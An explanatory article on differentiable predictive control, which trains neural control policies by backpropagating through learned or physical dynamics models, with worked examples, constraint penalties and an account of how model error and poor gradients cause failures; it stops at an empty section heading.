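# Differentiable predictive control: training policies by gradients through learned dynamics models, and what model error does in closed loop

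## What is differentiable predictive control, and what problem does it solve?

Differentiable predictive control (DPC) is a method for building automatic controllers for physical systems, such as the heating in a house or the current in an electric motor. An engineer fits a mathematical model of the system to recorded measurements, then uses the model to train a neural network that turns measurements into control commands. The network is a flexible function with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. "Predictive" means that training uses the model's forecasts of how the system will behave some way into the future. "Differentiable" means that a computer can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the controller's forecast performance, and so which way to adjust the weight to improve it.

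DPC is meant to save computing time while the controller is running. Model predictive control (MPC), an older method, plans ahead with a model but solves a new optimisation problem at every control step. Many systems move too quickly for that, or have only a small, cheap processor on board. DPC does the optimisation during training, so the processor then only has to evaluate the network.

### Control terms, with a heated building as the example

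Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) report in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control* that buildings account for roughly 40% of energy demand, and heating, ventilation and air conditioning for nearly half of that. They study how to make a house use less electricity when the price is high. Walls and floors store heat, so a controller can warm the house while electricity is cheap and run the heating less when the price rises.

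Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*. Here, the plant is the house and its heating. Researchers often use a detailed simulator in place of the real system, and they call that the plant too. Xu and colleagues, for example, use EnergyPlus, a building-physics program.

The *state* is the set of quantities one needs to know now to predict what happens next. For a room, it includes the wall temperatures as well as the air temperature, because a room at 20 degrees cools faster when its walls are cold than when they are warm. The *input* is whatever the controller can set, in this case the heating power. Weather and electricity prices also matter, but the controller can't set them.

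A *cost* is a single number that measures how undesirable a stretch of operation is. For the house, it might be the electricity bill plus a penalty for each degree a room is above or below its target temperature. A *constraint* is a limit. For example, the bedroom should stay above 18 degrees, and the heater cannot exceed its rated power.

A timer that runs the heating from five to seven every morning works in *open loop*, because it follows a fixed schedule whatever the temperature. A thermostat works in *closed loop*, because each input depends on the temperature just measured, so it responds if somebody opens a window. But errors can grow in closed loop, because each input affects the next measurement, which affects the next input.

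The *policy* is the rule that maps measurements and targets to an input. A simple example is a thermostat's policy of turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21.

### Model predictive control

A thermostat reacts to the present temperature and cannot heat the house at three o'clock because electricity becomes expensive at five. MPC can. At each step the computer starts from the measured state and uses a model to predict the trajectory that a candidate sequence of inputs would produce over the next $N$ steps, the *horizon*. It then searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost that keeps within the limits. Drgoňa, Kiš and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Predictive Control*, write a standard version as

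$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(\|y_k-r\|^2_{Q_r}+\|u_k-u_{k-1}\|^2_{Q_{du}}\right)$$

subject to a linear model $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k$ and to lower and upper bounds on states and inputs. Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input, $y_k$ the predicted output (the room temperature) and $r$ the target. The first term charges for missing the target and the second for abrupt changes in heating power. The weights $Q_r$ and $Q_{du}$ set the balance between them.

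After finding the best sequence of inputs, the controller applies only the first. It then measures the state again, moves the horizon forward one step and solves the problem again. Repeating this at every step provides feedback, because each new measurement reflects the effects of everything the model did not predict, including the open window.

The drawback is that the controller must solve an optimisation problem at every step. A house changes slowly enough to leave some time for this, although Xu and colleagues note that using a neural network as the model makes each problem harder to solve. Faster systems leave much less time. Drgoňa and colleagues worked with a laboratory device in which a fan blows air up a vertical tube to hold a float at a chosen height. The controller had to issue a new fan command every quarter of a second, and solving the optimisation took longer than that.

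### Precomputing the answer, or imitating it

*Explicit MPC* solves the problem in advance for every possible situation. The best input depends only on the current state, the target and the previous input, which together form a vector $p$. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits, the space of possible $p$ divides into flat-sided regions, and the optimal input in region $i$ is $u=\alpha_i p+\beta_i$. At run time, the controller finds the region that contains the current $p$ and evaluates that region's formula.

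The controller for a one-room house with a one-step horizon would have three regions. It would apply full power when the room is very cold and no power when it is warm, and in between the power would fall in a straight line as the temperature rises. Each region corresponds to a different set of active limits, and every extra step in the horizon adds limits that can combine with the earlier ones, so the number of regions grows very quickly. For the fan and float, which have one input and one output, Drgoňa and colleagues counted 108 regions at a horizon of five steps and 1,420 at ten. The ten-step controller, which looks only two and a half seconds ahead, took nearly three days to construct and occupied 65 megabytes, compared with 0.6 megabytes for the five-step one. At fifteen steps there were 5,333 regions, and they could not build the controller. Most explicit methods also require a linear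 model, which rules out many plants.

*Approximate MPC* also prepares the policy in advance, but the policy is no longer exact. An engineer runs an MPC controller in many situations, records its actions, and trains a neural network to reproduce them. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning. The engineer chooses the network's size, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of regions.

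Imitation still requires an expert, so someone has to design a working MPC controller, with its model and solver, and run it often enough to produce the training examples. Plain imitation also measures only how far the network's control input is from the expert's. It therefore penalizes a small discrepancy equally in the middle of the permitted temperature range, where it may be harmless, and at the edge, where it may break a limit.

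### The two-stage recipe

DPC trains the network directly on the control cost, so it needs no expert. The standard method, from Drgoňa, Tuor, Vrabie and their co-workers, has two stages.

In the first stage, the engineer fits a model to recordings of the plant's inputs and the outputs that followed. Training adjusts the model until, given a starting point and the recorded inputs, it reproduces the recorded outputs over many steps. Drgoňa and colleagues ask for data that are "sufficiently excited", meaning that the inputs varied enough to show how the plant responds to them. A year of records from a house whose owner never changed the heating schedule would be a poor basis for a model. Once the model is trained, the engineer freezes it.

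In the second stage the frozen model takes the plant's place. The computer draws a large number of scenarios, each with its own starting state, targets and limits. In every scenario the policy proposes an input, the model predicts the next state, the policy proposes another input for that state, and so on to the end of the horizon. The computer adds up the cost and adjusts the policy's weights to reduce it, using derivatives that it carries back through all the predicted steps. *SD-DPC*, a paper from October 2026, states the problem in what has become its usual form, given here in *SD-DPC* (2026)'s own notation:

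$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ell(x_t,u_{t-1},\psi_t)+\ell_N(x_N,\psi_N)\right)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t),\qquad u_t=\pi_w(x_t,\psi_t).$$

Here $F$ is the frozen model, $\pi_w$ is the policy with weights $w$, and $\psi_t$ contains the targets and limits at step $t$. The cost of one step is $\ell$, the extra cost on the final state is $\ell_N$, and the number of scenarios is $m$.

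The main difference from MPC is that DPC searches for a single function that has to work in every situation, rather than a list of inputs that suits one. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) draws the same contrast. Because the trained policy is a compromise across the sampled scenarios, it may be slightly worse than MPC in any one of them. In situations unlike any of the samples, it relies entirely on the network's extrapolation.

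The solver in the MPC problem above must also satisfy the constraints, whereas DPC only penalizes violations. If the predicted temperature $y$ exceeds the upper limit $\bar{y}$, DPC adds a multiple of $\max(0,\,y-\bar{y})^2$ to the training loss. A policy that slightly exceeds the limit can still achieve a lower total loss by reducing the other terms, unless the engineer makes the penalty large enough.

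The method needed little data from the real fan and float. Drgoňa and colleagues recorded 9,000 measurements at quarter-second intervals, a little under 40 minutes of operation, and fitted a neural model to them. They then trained the policy without new measurements, using made-up scenarios in which the float's past positions, target and limits all followed sine waves. The policy takes 128 numbers as input: the float's last 32 positions, and the target and both limits for the next 32 steps. It returns 32 fan commands. As in MPC, the controller applies only the first command, then measures again. Unlike explicit MPC, the policy receives future targets, so it can start moving the float before the target changes.

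The model can come from known physics instead of data. *Towards Industrial Application* (2026), a study of current control in electric motors, trains its policy through the motor's physical equations over a horizon of five steps. Physical equations also have errors, for example when a resistance drifts with temperature, but a learned model can be wrong in more ways because physical laws don't constrain it.

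### Origins

Researchers were training controllers through learned models thirty years before the method had its present name. In 1990 Nguyen and Widrow, in *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, described a neural network controller that backs a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. They first trained another network, the emulator, to predict how the truck moves, using random steering. The controller then learned to steer in about 20,000 attempts, starting with easy positions close to the dock. Unlike DPC, their method computed the final parking error from the truck's actual equations of motion and used the emulator only to pass back the derivatives.

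Jordan and Rumelhart described the general idea in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (1991) and again in a longer paper in 1992. They considered a "distal teacher", who can specify the desired outcome (where the hand should end up) but not the action that achieves it (which muscles to contract). A learned model of how actions lead to outcomes converts an error in the outcome into a correction to the action.

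*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) used a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum on a cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. It ran each new policy on the device and refitted the model to the results, whereas the basic DPC recipe collects its data once.

Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2020) applied the approach to constrained linear systems as an alternative to MPC in *Constrained Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Stable System Identification and Control*. A paper later that year extended it to nonlinear systems and had "differentiable predictive control" in its title.

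### Trained on the model, run on the plant

In the second stage, the computer reduces the cost that the model predicts. The cost that matters is the one the controller later incurs on the plant, and the two costs agree only as far as the model matches the plant. Plant-model mismatch is control engineers' term for the difference between the model and the plant.

Feedback can turn a model error into oscillation. Suppose a model predicts that one extra kilowatt for one step warms a room by half a degree. A policy that tries to remove any deviation in a single step will then add two kilowatts for every degree the room is too cold and subtract two for every degree it is too warm. This works perfectly in the model. But if a kilowatt warms the real room by a full degree, a room that is one degree too cold will be one degree too warm a step later, then one degree too cold again, and it will never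 settle. If a kilowatt warms the room by slightly more than a degree, the swings will grow until the heater reaches its limits. Measuring the temperature at every step does not prevent this, because the policy's response to each measurement is tuned to the wrong model.

Real policies are usually less aggressive than this one, and feedback often corrects for a moderately wrong model, but training does not show when it will fail to. Xu and colleagues point out that a policy that respects every limit in the model's predictions may still break limits on the plant, and that earlier work on DPC for a building with several heating zones had reported mismatch as a limitation and left it for later. The formal guarantees that Drgoňa and colleagues derive for linear systems assume that the model matches the plant exactly, which a model fitted to a finite set of noisy measurements will not do.

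## How does a gradient reach the policy through a predicted trajectory?

To improve a policy, DPC uses the *gradient* of the predicted cost, which consists of one derivative for each of the policy's weights. Each derivative measures how the cost would change if that weight changed slightly. Changing a weight changes an input, the input changes the next predicted state, and that state changes every state and input after it. DPC finds the gradient by working back along this chain from the cost to the weights.

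### The training problem in full

The version of the problem given earlier folded the penalties for broken limits into the cost of each step. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2024), in *Learning Constrained Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees*, write them out separately. In the notation used so far, the computer looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$J(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\Big(\ell(x_{t+1},u_t,r_{t+1})+Q_x\,p_x(x_{t+1})+Q_u\,p_u(u_t)\Big)+Q_N\,p_N(x_N)\right]$$

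$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=F(x_t,u_t),\qquad u_t=\pi_w(x_t,\psi_t).$$

Here $r$ is the target, and $\ell$ no longer includes the penalties. The penalty $p_x$ is zero while the state is within its limits and positive outside them, and $p_u$ does the same for the input. The numbers $Q_x$, $Q_u$ and $Q_N$ weight the terms.

The last term, $p_N$, penalizes the final state because the sum ignores everything after step $N$. Otherwise, a policy could end the horizon badly and not be penalized for it. In one *SD-DPC* test, a point had to travel around an obstacle to a target, and the trained policy kept applying input after the point arrived. Penalizing any input at the target fixed this.

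By choosing the scenarios, the engineer chooses the situations in which the policy will be good. *Towards Industrial Application* drew 50,000 operating points for an electric motor, with currents between −15 and 15 amperes and speeds from standstill to the top of the motor's rated range. It used 40,000 of these for training and the rest for checking. The model has to be accurate across this whole range.

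### A model for the fan and float

For the float in the air tube, Drgoňa and colleagues built the model $F$ from four blocks, each of them a neural network or a simpler function:

$$x_{k+1}=f_x(x_k)+f_u(u_k),\qquad y_k=f_y(x_k),\qquad x_0=f_o(y_{1-N},\dots,y_0).$$

The sensor measures only the float's position $y$, which is not enough to predict its motion, so the state $x$ is a list of 30 numbers that the model learns to compute. The block $f_o$ produces the first state from past measurements. At each step, $f_x$ advances the state, $f_u$ adds the effect of the fan command, and $f_y$ converts the state into a position. In the experiment, the researchers simplified $f_o$ to use only the latest position, although one reading isn't enough to tell whether the float is rising or falling.

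Adding $f_u(u)$ to $f_x(x)$ means that a command has the same immediate effect on the state whatever the state is. This approximation is reasonable for some plants but poor for others. For example, opening a window cools a warm room faster than a cool one.

Each training trajectory lasts 32 steps, or eight seconds, with each predicted state feeding the next prediction. The main part of the loss is

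$$\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\|y^{\text{true}}_k-y_k\|^2+Q_{dx}\|x_k-x_{k-1}\|^2\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded stretches. The first term is the prediction error and the second, with $Q_{dx}=0.2$, discourages jumps in the hidden state. Further penalties keep the predicted positions in a plausible range and limit the size of $f_u$. A model trained only to predict one step ahead would never have to cope with its own errors, whereas here an error at step 3 also spoils steps 4 to 32.

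The horizons for fitting the model and training the policy don't have to match. *SD-DPC* fits short formulas instead of neural networks, using predictions of three or five steps, and then trains policies over 50 or 100 steps. This worked because the formulas were almost exact. Their largest error over 50 steps was below 0.0014 on new trajectories from the simulated plants. The result is weaker evidence for plants with noisy measurements, where a model may be accurate for five steps but poor by the fiftieth.

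### The algorithm

Once the model is fitted and frozen, the computer trains the policy in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios.
2. Roll each scenario forward, adding up the cost and penalties and storing every state and input.
3. Average the total cost over the batch, then work backwards through the stored steps to find the gradient.
4. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the cost. Return to step 1 until the cost on separate validation scenarios stops falling.

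Some versions keep adjusting the model while the policy trains. Examples include *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie, 2022) and Xu and colleagues' work on buildings.

In a common variant of the rollout, the policy computes all $N$ inputs at the start instead of one at each step. The policies for the float, the motor and the house work this way. The motor policy has ten outputs during training, two voltages for each of five steps. The real drive uses only the first pair, so the engineers deleted the other eight outputs, which cut the network from 148 weights to 92. The deleted outputs still influenced the first pair, because training optimized all five pairs together.

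In this variant, the later inputs in a training rollout do not depend on the predicted states. Feedback occurs only on the plant, where the controller reruns the policy after every measurement.

### Working backwards from the cost

Over one step, changing a policy weight changes the input, which changes the next state, which changes the cost. Multiplying the three corresponding derivatives gives the derivative of the cost with respect to the weight.

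Over several steps there are many routes from a weight to the cost, and a recursion adds them all up. Let $C$ be the cost of one scenario, penalties included. Let $\lambda_t$ be the change in $C$ for a small change in the state $x_t$, counting everything that follows from it, and let $g_t$ be the same for the input $u_t$. The last state has no later effects, so the recursion starts there and moves back in time:

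$$\lambda_N=\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_N},$$

$$g_t=\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_t}+B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1},$$

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_t}+A_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}+K_t^{\top}g_t.$$

The terms $\partial C/\partial x_t$ and $\partial C/\partial u_t$ count only the places where $x_t$ or $u_t$ itself appears in the cost. The other factors are

- $A_t=\partial F/\partial x$, how the model's next state responds to the present state;
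- $B_t=\partial F/\partial u$, how the model's next state responds to the input, called the *input sensitivity*;
- $K_t=\partial \pi_w/\partial x$, how strongly the policy reacts to the state.

The second line shows that an input affects the total cost in two ways, through its own cost and through the next state. A state affects it in the same two ways, and also through the policy's reaction to that state. If the policy computes all the inputs at the start, it doesn't react to later states, so this third term disappears.

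The gradient then collects the effect of the weights on every input:

$$\nabla_w C=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(\frac{\partial \pi_w}{\partial w}\right)_t^{\top}g_t.$$

Averaging this over the scenarios gives the gradient of $J$. Machine-learning researchers call this calculation *backpropagation through time*, and software such as PyTorch does it automatically. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, use the same recursion with rewards instead of costs. For example, *Bridging Imagination and Reality for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to trajectories from a learned model and averages over random noise.

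One could also compute the gradient forwards, by tracking how each state depends on each weight. The float's state has 30 entries and its policy has 7,272 weights, so this would mean carrying 30 × 7,272 numbers, about 218,000, from step to step. The backward recursion carries only the 30 entries of $\lambda_t$, but it needs memory to store the rollout. Over long horizons, repeated multiplication by $A_t$, $B_t$ and $K_t$ can make the gradient explode or vanish, even with a perfect model.

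### A worked example

Take a plant with one state, which the controller should bring to zero. The model is $x_{t+1}=x_t+0.5u_t$ and the policy is $u_t=-kx_t$, with a single weight $k$. The rollout starts at $x_0=1$ and lasts two steps, and the cost is

$$C=x_1^2+x_2^2+0.1\,(u_0^2+u_1^2).$$

With $k=0.5$, the forward pass gives

$$u_0=-0.5,\quad x_1=0.75,\quad u_1=-0.375,\quad x_2=0.5625,$$

and the cost is $0.5625+0.3164+0.0391\approx 0.918$.

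For the backward pass, $A=1$, $B=0.5$ and $K=-k=-0.5$ at every step. The recursion begins with the last state:

$$\lambda_2=2x_2=1.125$$

$$g_1=0.2u_1+0.5\lambda_2=-0.075+0.5625=0.4875$$

$$\lambda_1=2x_1+\lambda_2-0.5g_1=1.5+1.125-0.24375=2.38125$$

$$g_0=0.2u_0+0.5\lambda_1=-0.1+1.190625=1.090625$$

Since $u_t=-kx_t$, raising $k$ by a small amount changes each input by $-x_t$ times that amount, if the state stays fixed. The derivative is therefore

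$$\frac{dC}{dk}=-x_0g_0-x_1g_1=-1.090625-0.365625=-1.45625.$$

This example is small enough to check directly. Substituting the policy into the model gives $x_1=1-k/2$ and $x_2=(1-k/2)^2$, so the cost is a function of $k$ alone:

$$C(k)=\left(1-\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^2+\left(1-\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^4+0.1k^2\left[1+\left(1-\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

Its derivative at $k=0.5$ is $-0.75-0.84375+0.1375=-1.45625$, the same number. The derivative is negative, so a larger $k$, meaning a more forceful policy, would lower the cost. Raising $k$ by a tenth of the derivative's magnitude, to about 0.646, lowers the cost from 0.918 to 0.730.

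### The gradient depends on the model's derivatives

The factors $A_t$ and $B_t$ are derivatives of the model, but the model is fitted only to match its predictions to recorded outputs, so its derivatives can be inaccurate even when its predictions are good.

Suppose all the recordings in the worked example came from a plant already running with $k=0.5$. Every recorded input was then exactly $-0.5x$, and every next state was $x+0.5(-0.5x)=0.75x$. A model that ignores the input, $x_{t+1}=0.75x_t$, fits these recordings perfectly. It also predicts the same states as before and the same cost of 0.918. But its input sensitivity is zero, so the derivative with respect to $k$ becomes +0.156 instead of −1.456. In this model the state shrinks without any input, and inputs only add to the cost, so training would reduce $k$ to zero. On the plant the state would then stay at 1.

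Real data are rarely this uninformative, and varied inputs would expose the false model at once. Some evidence also suggests that better derivatives help. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) added a term for derivative error when fitting a model, and a policy for a simulated two-legged walker then learned faster. Estimating that error took so much computation that the paper's standard method omits the term.

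Some methods, like Nguyen and Widrow's for the truck, take the states from the plant and only the derivatives from a model. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015) runs the backward recursion along trajectories from the real environment, using a learned model's derivatives. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (2023) does something similar with approximate physical equations. This prevents errors in predicted states from building up over the rollout, although errors in the derivatives remain. But a changed policy produces a new trajectory, so these methods have to keep running the plant. DPC avoids that by taking both from the model.

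Another option is to differentiate through a physics simulator. *Torch-DPhys* (2026) does this for a test facility with three connected fluid loops, for which earlier work had trained policies through learned models. It rewrites the facility's simulator in PyTorch and passes gradients through 300 simulated steps, covering 60 seconds. This removes the error of the learned model, but the simulator may still differ from the facility.

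### Penalties for breaking limits

The squared penalty described earlier, $\max(0,y-\bar y)^2$, has a derivative of zero inside the limit and $2(y-\bar y)$ outside. The gradient that pushes $y$ back towards the limit therefore shrinks with the violation, so a policy can settle slightly outside.

For the float, Drgoňa and colleagues gave a missed target a weight of 1 and a broken position limit a weight of 2. Their synthetic scenarios allowed a target of 0.8 together with an upper limit of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the other terms, the best steady position $y$ minimises $(y-0.8)^2+2\max(0,y-0.6)^2$, which gives $y\approx0.667$, a third of the way from the limit to the target. A weight of 100 would bring it down to 0.602. The drawback of a very large weight is that the penalty's gradient far outweighs the gradients of the other terms whenever a limit is broken.

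A penalty without the square, $\max(0,y-\bar y)$, has the same gradient however small the violation. In the same example, any weight above 0.4 puts the best position exactly at the limit. *SD-DPC* uses this form for its obstacle. The disadvantage is that the gradient jumps at the limit.

A third kind, the *log barrier*, adds a term such as $-\log(\bar y-y)$, which grows without bound as $y$ approaches the limit from inside, so it penalizes the policy before a violation happens. But it is undefined beyond the limit, which is a problem at the start of training, when the policy often breaks limits. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* therefore combines barriers with the softer penalties.

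### Inputs at their limits

Limits on inputs are easier to enforce than limits on states, because the policy computes the input itself. Its last operation can replace any value outside the permitted range with the nearest limit, so a heater command of 120% becomes 100%. Control engineers say such an input *saturates*.

Clipping the policy's output keeps the input within its limits but blocks the gradient whenever the output exceeds them. If the policy outputs 120%, a small change in a weight might raise that to 121%, but the heater still receives 100%, so the derivative of the heater input with respect to that weight is zero. If the policy saturates in the wrong direction in every scenario, training cannot correct it.

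*SD-DPC* deals with this by using a different derivative in the backward pass. The forward pass cuts off the input exactly, so the predicted states and costs are those of the saturated system. In the backward pass, the computer replaces the derivative of the cut-off by

$$\gamma=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \underline u-b\le v\le \bar u+b,\\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v$ is the value before the cut-off, $\underline u$ and $\bar u$ are the limits, $b$ is a small margin and $\epsilon$ is a small "leak". In two of the three test problems $b=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.01$.

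Suppose the input in the worked example is limited to between −0.3 and 0.3, and training starts from $k=-0.5$, which has the wrong sign and drives the state away from zero. The policy outputs 0.5 and then 0.575, but both are clipped to 0.3, so the state grows to 1.15 and then 1.30. The true derivative with respect to $k$ is zero, so training without the leak would be stuck. With a leak of 0.01, the recursion gives a derivative of about −0.041, which is small but moves $k$ upwards, in the right direction.

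A full leak, $\epsilon=1$, would move it much faster, and many researchers use this under the name *straight-through estimator*. However, a full leak also produces a gradient where changing the policy can't improve the result. At $k=0.5$ in the same example, both inputs are at −0.3 and a larger $k$ would change nothing, yet the full leak gives a derivative of −1.87. Training would keep increasing $k$ with no benefit in this scenario, possibly making the results in others worse. A leak of 0.01 gives −0.02, which true gradients from unsaturated scenarios easily outweigh.

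A derivative of zero would cause another problem in SD-DPC. Its policies are short formulas, and training shrinks their coefficients and deletes those that become too small. A coefficient that received no gradient from the cost would only shrink, so training might delete a useful term.

Whole-number decisions cause the same difficulty. In *Learning to Solve Parametric Mixed-Integer Optimal Control Problems via Differentiable Predictive Control*, Boldocký, Dadras Javan and colleagues (2025) simulated two heat-storage tanks with two adjustable heat pumps and up to three on/off heating rods. The policy has to round its output to a whole number of rods, and rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. They rounded in the forward pass and used the derivative of a smooth curve in the backward pass.

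Policies trained with three versions of this idea had objective values 11 to 17% above the exact optimum with a horizon of 10 steps, and less than 1% above it with 30 steps. At 30 steps, the exact solver took almost four seconds per decision on average, while the slowest policy took a thousandth of a second. The model in these tests was identical to the simulated plant. The method does not guarantee that the policy will keep the tanks within their limits.

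### Learning from sampled costs

Reinforcement learning often trains a policy without differentiating the dynamics. In the worked example, one could run the system with $k=0.4$ and $k=0.6$, observe costs of 1.076 and 0.784, and estimate the slope as −1.46 without knowing $A$ or $B$. But doing a separate pair of runs for each of the float policy's 7,272 weights would be too slow to be practical.

The standard remedy is to make the policy choose its inputs partly at random, so that each run tests many small changes at once. The gradient of the average cost is then

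$$\nabla_w \mathbb{E}[C]=\mathbb{E}\left[C\sum_t\nabla_w\log\pi_w(u_t\mid x_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_w(u_t\mid x_t)$ is now the probability of choosing $u_t$ in state $x_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The formula makes inputs from cheap runs more likely and inputs from expensive runs less likely. If the runs take place on the plant, the estimate is right on average for the plant, whatever any model predicts.

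The disadvantage is noise. A run's cost depends on all of its random inputs, so the estimate settles only after many runs. *Towards Industrial Application* adds that random inputs are hard to try on a real power converter. In DPC, one rollout per scenario is enough, and *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point for any deterministic model and policy. The gradient from that rollout is exact for the model, but not necessarily for the real system.

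### Learning from an expert's inputs

Imitation of MPC uses an even simpler gradient. In the formula for $\nabla_w C$, it amounts to replacing $g_t$, the effect of an input on the whole future cost, with the difference between the policy's input and the expert's, so it needs no derivative of the dynamics.

*SD-DPC* directly compares the two objectives. The researchers first trained a neural policy with DPC to steer a point around a circular obstacle. They then trained two policies with the same twelve-term formula. One learned from the control cost, including the obstacle penalty, and the other learned to copy the neural policy's inputs. The policy trained on the control cost steered the point into the obstacle in one of 500 test scenarios. The copy did so in 60.8% of them, and in the worst case the point passed 0.8 from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1.5.

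The copy's inputs differed from the neural policy's by at most 0.08 in the states the neural policy visited, where the copy had training data. But small differences led the copy into other states, where the error reached 0.35. The neural policy passed within about 0.02 of the obstacle, so there was almost no room for error.

The comparison somewhat favours direct training, because the researchers chose the twelve terms for the directly trained policy. An imitation method could also query the expert in the new states the copy reaches. Still, both policies had the same form, so the training objective is the most likely cause of such a large difference.

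### Differentiating through an MPC solver

The name "differentiable MPC" usually refers to a different method. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos et al., 2018) keeps the MPC solver as the controller and uses gradients to learn the cost and the model inside it. This requires knowing how the solver's solution changes when a model parameter changes.

A one-step case shows the principle. Suppose the solver chooses $u$ to minimise $(x+bu)^2+0.1u^2$, where $b$ is the input sensitivity in its model. At the best $u$ the derivative of this cost is zero:

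$$2b(x+bu)+0.2u=0.$$

If $b$ changes slightly, $u$ has to change so that the equation still holds. Differentiating the equation gives

$$\frac{du}{db}=-\frac{2x+4bu}{2b^2+0.2}.$$

For $x=1$ and $b=0.5$, the best input is about −1.43 and its derivative with respect to $b$ is about 1.22. Computing this derivative requires only the final solution, not the solver's intermediate steps. In a full MPC problem, the corresponding equations are the *KKT conditions*, which every constrained optimum satisfies under mild assumptions. Amos and colleagues showed that solving them for the derivatives takes about as much computation as one extra solver step.

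This works only if the solver has reached an optimum. The researchers warn that it often fails to do so when the model is a neural network, and the gradients are then usually wrong. Learning can stall even when every solution is exact. In one test, they tried to recover a linear model from only an expert's inputs, starting from eight random guesses. Half the runs found the true model, and the others got stuck at a wrong one.

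In DPC the gradient normally adjusts the policy while the model stays fixed, and the finished controller needs no solver. Recent work combines parts of DPC and MPC. *TurboMPC* (2026) rolls out a trajectory in which an MPC solver chooses each input, then passes gradients back through all the solutions to train a small network that sets the solver's cost function. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) uses a similar construction for reinforcement learning. Keeping the solver preserves explicit constraints while the controller runs, but it brings back the computation that DPC was meant to avoid. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) reports that even a solver designed for large batches on GPUs takes more computation than evaluating a simple neural network.

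## When do these gradients mislead even if the model is right?

Training can fail because the model is wrong or because the gradient is poor. If the model is wrong, the predicted cost falls as it should, but the policy performs badly on the plant. If the gradient is poor, even the predicted cost stays high or jumps around, because the updates move the policy's weights in unhelpful directions. Better data can correct a wrong model but not a poor gradient. From here on, we assume that the model matches the plant exactly.

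Even an exact derivative can be useless for training. It describes the effect of a vanishingly small change in one scenario, whereas training takes larger steps and needs a direction that helps on average across many scenarios.

### A hundred factors in a row

The backward recursion carries $\lambda$, the effect of the state on the cost, from each step to the one before. Substituting the line for $g_t$ into the line for $\lambda_t$ shows what happens on the way:

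$$\lambda_t=\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_t}+K_t^\top\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_t}+(A_t+B_tK_t)^\top\lambda_{t+1}.$$

Each step back multiplies $\lambda$ by another matrix of derivatives, or *Jacobian*. In the worked example, this matrix is the single number $1-k/2$. A gentle policy with $k=0.2$ gives 0.9, and the gradient *vanishes* over 100 steps because $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003. On the same plant, a policy with the wrong sign, $k=-0.2$, gives 1.1, and the gradient *explodes* because $1.1^{100}$ is about 13,800.

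If the policy computes all its inputs at the start, the factor is $A_t$ alone, so an unstable plant such as an upright pendulum makes the gradient grow however good the policy is. When the state has many entries, the matrices can stretch some directions and shrink others, so parts of the same gradient can explode while others vanish.

A vanishing gradient is often correct. If a house keeps 90% of its extra warmth from one hour to the next, only 28% remains after twelve hours, so heating at midnight has little effect on the temperature at noon. A vanishing gradient becomes a problem when an early input has a small effect on a much later outcome with a very large penalty, because penalties at nearer times then dominate the gradient.

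### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the trajectories no longer resemble each other. The gradients from two nearly identical scenarios can then point in unrelated directions.

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) found that backpropagating through a learned model can give gradients too noisy to use. They were modifying PILCO, the method that learned to balance a pendulum from a few seconds of data. PILCO approximates the distribution of predicted states with a Gaussian at every step. They instead simulated 1,000 separate trajectories through the learned model and backpropagated through each one. When they varied the policy's weights along a straight line, the gradient's variance was about 400,000 times larger at one end than at the other, where the gradient was usable. They estimated that an accurate average at the noisy end would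 take 400 million trajectories. The average cost still appeared to change smoothly with the weights there, so a good direction for updating them existed.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, saw the same growth when they backpropagated through a physics simulation of Ant, a four-legged robot. The variance of the gradient rose exponentially with the number of steps. Training through 400 steps never produced a useful policy, despite an extensive search over settings. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses only sampled rewards, easily beat all their gradient-based attempts. When they multiplied the initial policy's weights by 0.01, the gradients stopped exploding. The policy therefore affects how chaotic the rollout is, as expected from the factor $A_t+B_tK_t$.

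Rounding errors in the predicted states can change a gradient's direction even when its size shows no sign of a problem. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated how the motion of a simulated chain of masses depends on the stiffness of its springs, in both single and double precision. The losses differed by at most about two parts in 10,000, and the gradients' size showed nothing unusual. But the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from almost 1 at 20 steps to 0.79 at 80 and 0.48 at 320.

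### Jumps, flat regions and local minima

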